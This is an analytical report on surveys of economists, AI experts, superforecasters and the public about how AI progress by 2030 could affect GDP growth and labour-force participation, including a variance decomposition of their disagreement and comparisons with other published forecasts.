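The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
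| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people |

In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. But the scenarios don't specify how many firms use AI, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay its use.

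The rapid scenario comes close to AGI. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive tasks and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. AGI as defined here covers essentially all cognitive tasks, but it does not include robots, which the scenario does.

### Modest growth even with rapid progress

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. The "overall" columns show what people actually expect, taking all scenarios into account.

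| | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2045–49 | 80% interval for rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even if AI and robots outperform people at most work by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year two decades later. That would still make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than under the economists' overall forecast.

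Industry could change much more than the growth rate does. In the rapid scenario, economists expect skilled trade and industrial jobs to fall from about 13 percent of the labor force to 8 percent by 2050. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent. The researchers attribute roughly half of that decline, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

In their written comments, economists most often gave slow diffusion as the reason for their modest growth forecasts, citing the decades that electrification, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. Some thought unrest or a catastrophe caused by AI could reduce growth.

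The economists' productivity forecasts look low given their own forecasts of AI use. In the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. They also expect TFP to grow by 2 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent recently, which adds up to an extra 5 percent over five years. Under the formula from the three-scenario model, these forecasts work out to a log gain of about 0.4 per use, or 49 percent more output, which is within the range of 0.30 to 0.45 that Korinek and colleagues assume for the AI of mid-2026. The forecasts therefore imply that AI that surpasses people at most tasks would save no more per use than current tools do.

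This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. Counting work AI does without a worker would make the implied gain per use even smaller. The economists may expect the costs of reorganizing to offset much of the early benefit, or they may not have worked through everything the scenario implies.

### Splitting up the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute used a variance decomposition to find out what the economists disagree about. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. With several scenarios, it has two parts:

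total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Each part can then be divided again, into individual economists' own uncertainty and disagreement among economists.

The calculation starts with each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set. They had no such percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and worked out the missing curve from the others:

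overall average = p × rapid average + (1 − p) × slow-or-moderate average

Here p is the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an economist expects 2.5 percent growth overall, gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and expects 3.5 percent growth if it happens. That economist must then expect about 2.3 percent growth if it doesn't. A similar equation gives the variance. The researchers then pooled all the economists' curves and split the total variance into four parts.

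| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

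The second row measures disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, and the last row measures disagreement about how fast AI will progress. For growth in 2030, the variance from the first kind of disagreement is more than fifty times as large as the variance from the second. The standard deviations are about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points of growth. Most of the total variance comes from each economist being very unsure what would happen even in a known scenario, rather than from disagreement between economists.

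The economists' disagreement about how likely rapid progress is has little effect on their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If one economist chose 6.7 percent and another chose 20 percent, and both expected rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario differ more, with quartiles of 2.9 and 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

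### Why Cunningham concluded the opposite

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes its author, the economist Tom Cunningham, as concluding that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's abilities will improve, and much less over how AI will spread through the economy or how well it can substitute for people.

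The top of Cunningham's table supports this. Twelve estimates are 2.8 percentage points or less, and the other two are 18 and 30. The two high figures come from Korinek and Suh's scenarios and from GATE, models in which AI eventually automates most or all work. A model's output isn't always its author's forecast, and Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he does not expect growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

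Economic assumptions matter more among the twelve lower estimates, which still differ by a factor of 40. The highest comes from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who assumed in 2023 that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy. This gives a gain of 18 percent over ten years, and they add one percentage point a year for faster innovation. Acemoglu assumes a similar saving per task but applies it to only 4.6 percent of the economy, so most of the difference between the two estimates comes from how much work AI affects. That share depends on costs and adoption as well as AI's abilities.

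The estimates also aren't independent of one another. The Bank for International Settlements based its productivity assumption on the study by Baily and his co-authors and on one by Goldman Sachs. Studies for the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund reuse Acemoglu's method.

The two conclusions are compatible because they describe different groups. Most of the economists in the survey think even rapid progress would add only about a point to growth, so disagreement about progress has little effect on their forecasts. The effect is large in Cunningham's collection because very capable AI leads to explosive growth in some of the models. If the two economists in the earlier example both expected 20 percent growth after rapid progress, their different probabilities would put their overall forecasts about 2.4 points apart instead of 0.13.

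The survey included few people who expect such growth. When pooling the forecasts, the researchers capped growth at 10 percent a year so that outliers would not dominate the variance. They acknowledge that the sample may miss the most extreme views in the industry. For example, Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

### How robust is the finding?

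The decomposition misses some disagreement about AI progress because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. A quarter of the economists put the probability of slow progress at 17 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 60 percent or more. But median growth for 2030 is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one, so shifting 43 points of probability between them changes the overall forecast by only about 0.26 points. Within either scenario, the quartiles for growth are 0.7 to 0.8 points apart. Economists therefore still disagree more about growth within a scenario than about AI progress, though the true ratio is well below fifty to one.

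Respondents may also have read the same scenario differently. One economist might imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid while another imagines AI far beyond that level, and the decomposition would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this a minor problem because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This only reduces the problem, since they could still differ over how much faster.

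Some answers were mathematically inconsistent. For example, an economist might give such a narrow range for overall growth and such a wide one for the rapid scenario that the variance left for the other scenarios is negative. The researchers dropped these answers from the decomposition, removing 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers, depending on the question.

A simpler comparison without fitted curves gives a similar result. Economists whose probability of rapid progress was above the median predicted only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

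All respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions. It also closed before much of 2026's progress, including the release of GPT-6 Astra. A separate expert panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Newer models would therefore probably change the 14 percent probability of rapid progress more than the 3.5 percent economic forecast, unless they also changed economists' minds about diffusion.

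### Shenk's three assumptions

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, attributes the spread of forecasts to disagreement about which work AI can automate, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate innovation. The first question is mainly about AI and the second about the economy. The third is about both, because it depends on how well AI can do research and how much the extra research would raise growth. This explanation is compatible with both Cunningham's conclusion and the survey's.

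Korinek's forecast of 18 percent is a yearly rate, while Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a ten-year total. In yearly terms, the forecasts differ about 250-fold. Anton Shenk, a researcher at RAND, understates the difference as 25-fold because he compares the two figures directly.

Shenk proposes evidence that could settle each question. If institutions are the obstacle, adoption should level off in heavily regulated sectors such as healthcare. If AI is automating innovation, research output should start to grow with computing power instead of with the number of researchers. In May 2026 he thought the evidence so far favored the skeptics.

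His test for the first question is less convincing, because the wage pattern it relies on could appear with very small or very large gains. He argues that if copywriters' wages fall while nurses and tradespeople remain valuable, Acemoglu is right that AI can automate only easy tasks. But the extreme case of the three-scenario model combines the same wage pattern with 15 percent growth.

### What American adults expect

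In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They did not ask for a GDP forecast.

The median adult expects that by 2030 AI will handle six of the eight tasks and people will use it for 40 percent of the work it can do. The median answers imply that AI cuts the time for a suitable task by about a third. When the researchers ran each person's answers through their three-scenario model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path by 2030. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent. These figures cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030.

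The result depends heavily on how people judge AI's abilities. The six tasks correspond to 71 percent of cognitive work, but survey respondents in cognitive occupations gave a median estimate that AI could cover only 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030. Using that figure would reduce the GDP gain roughly in proportion, to a little over 3 percent. The lower estimate may be more accurate because people know their own jobs best, or it may be too low because they are reluctant to think of themselves as replaceable.

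The form of the question also matters. A gain of 8.6 percent by 2030 corresponds to average growth of about 3.7 percent a year over 2025–29. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public directly about growth, their median forecast was 2.4 percent. The samples and dates differ, but people asked directly may stay close to familiar growth rates. The model instead multiplies people's expectations about ability, use and time savings, and it leaves out recessions.

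### What the surveys can show about AGI

The economists' survey is more relevant to whether AGI would be enough for very fast growth than to whether large change requires it. Most economists surveyed don't expect growth above 10 percent a year, even with AI close to AGI and very capable robots. These forecasts are evidence of what economists believe, and many economists reason from earlier technologies that could not do research or help with their own adoption.

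The moderate scenario is more relevant to whether AGI is necessary, because its AI falls well short of AGI. The economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. On these forecasts, moderate progress adds almost half as much growth as rapid progress would. The adults' answers also point to a sizable gain without AGI, since AI that can do 71 percent of cognitive work is not AGI. The 8.6 percent figure, however, comes from the model.

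The 2050 forecasts don't isolate the long-run effect of AI short of AGI, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030. An economist who expects AGI by 2040 could include its effects in the 2050 forecast for any scenario. The rapid scenario also combines better thinking with better robots, so its forecasts don't separate the growth economists expect from each. A more direct test would be to ask economists to forecast growth through 2050 if AI stayed at the moderate scenario's level, and then if there were AGI but only today's robots.
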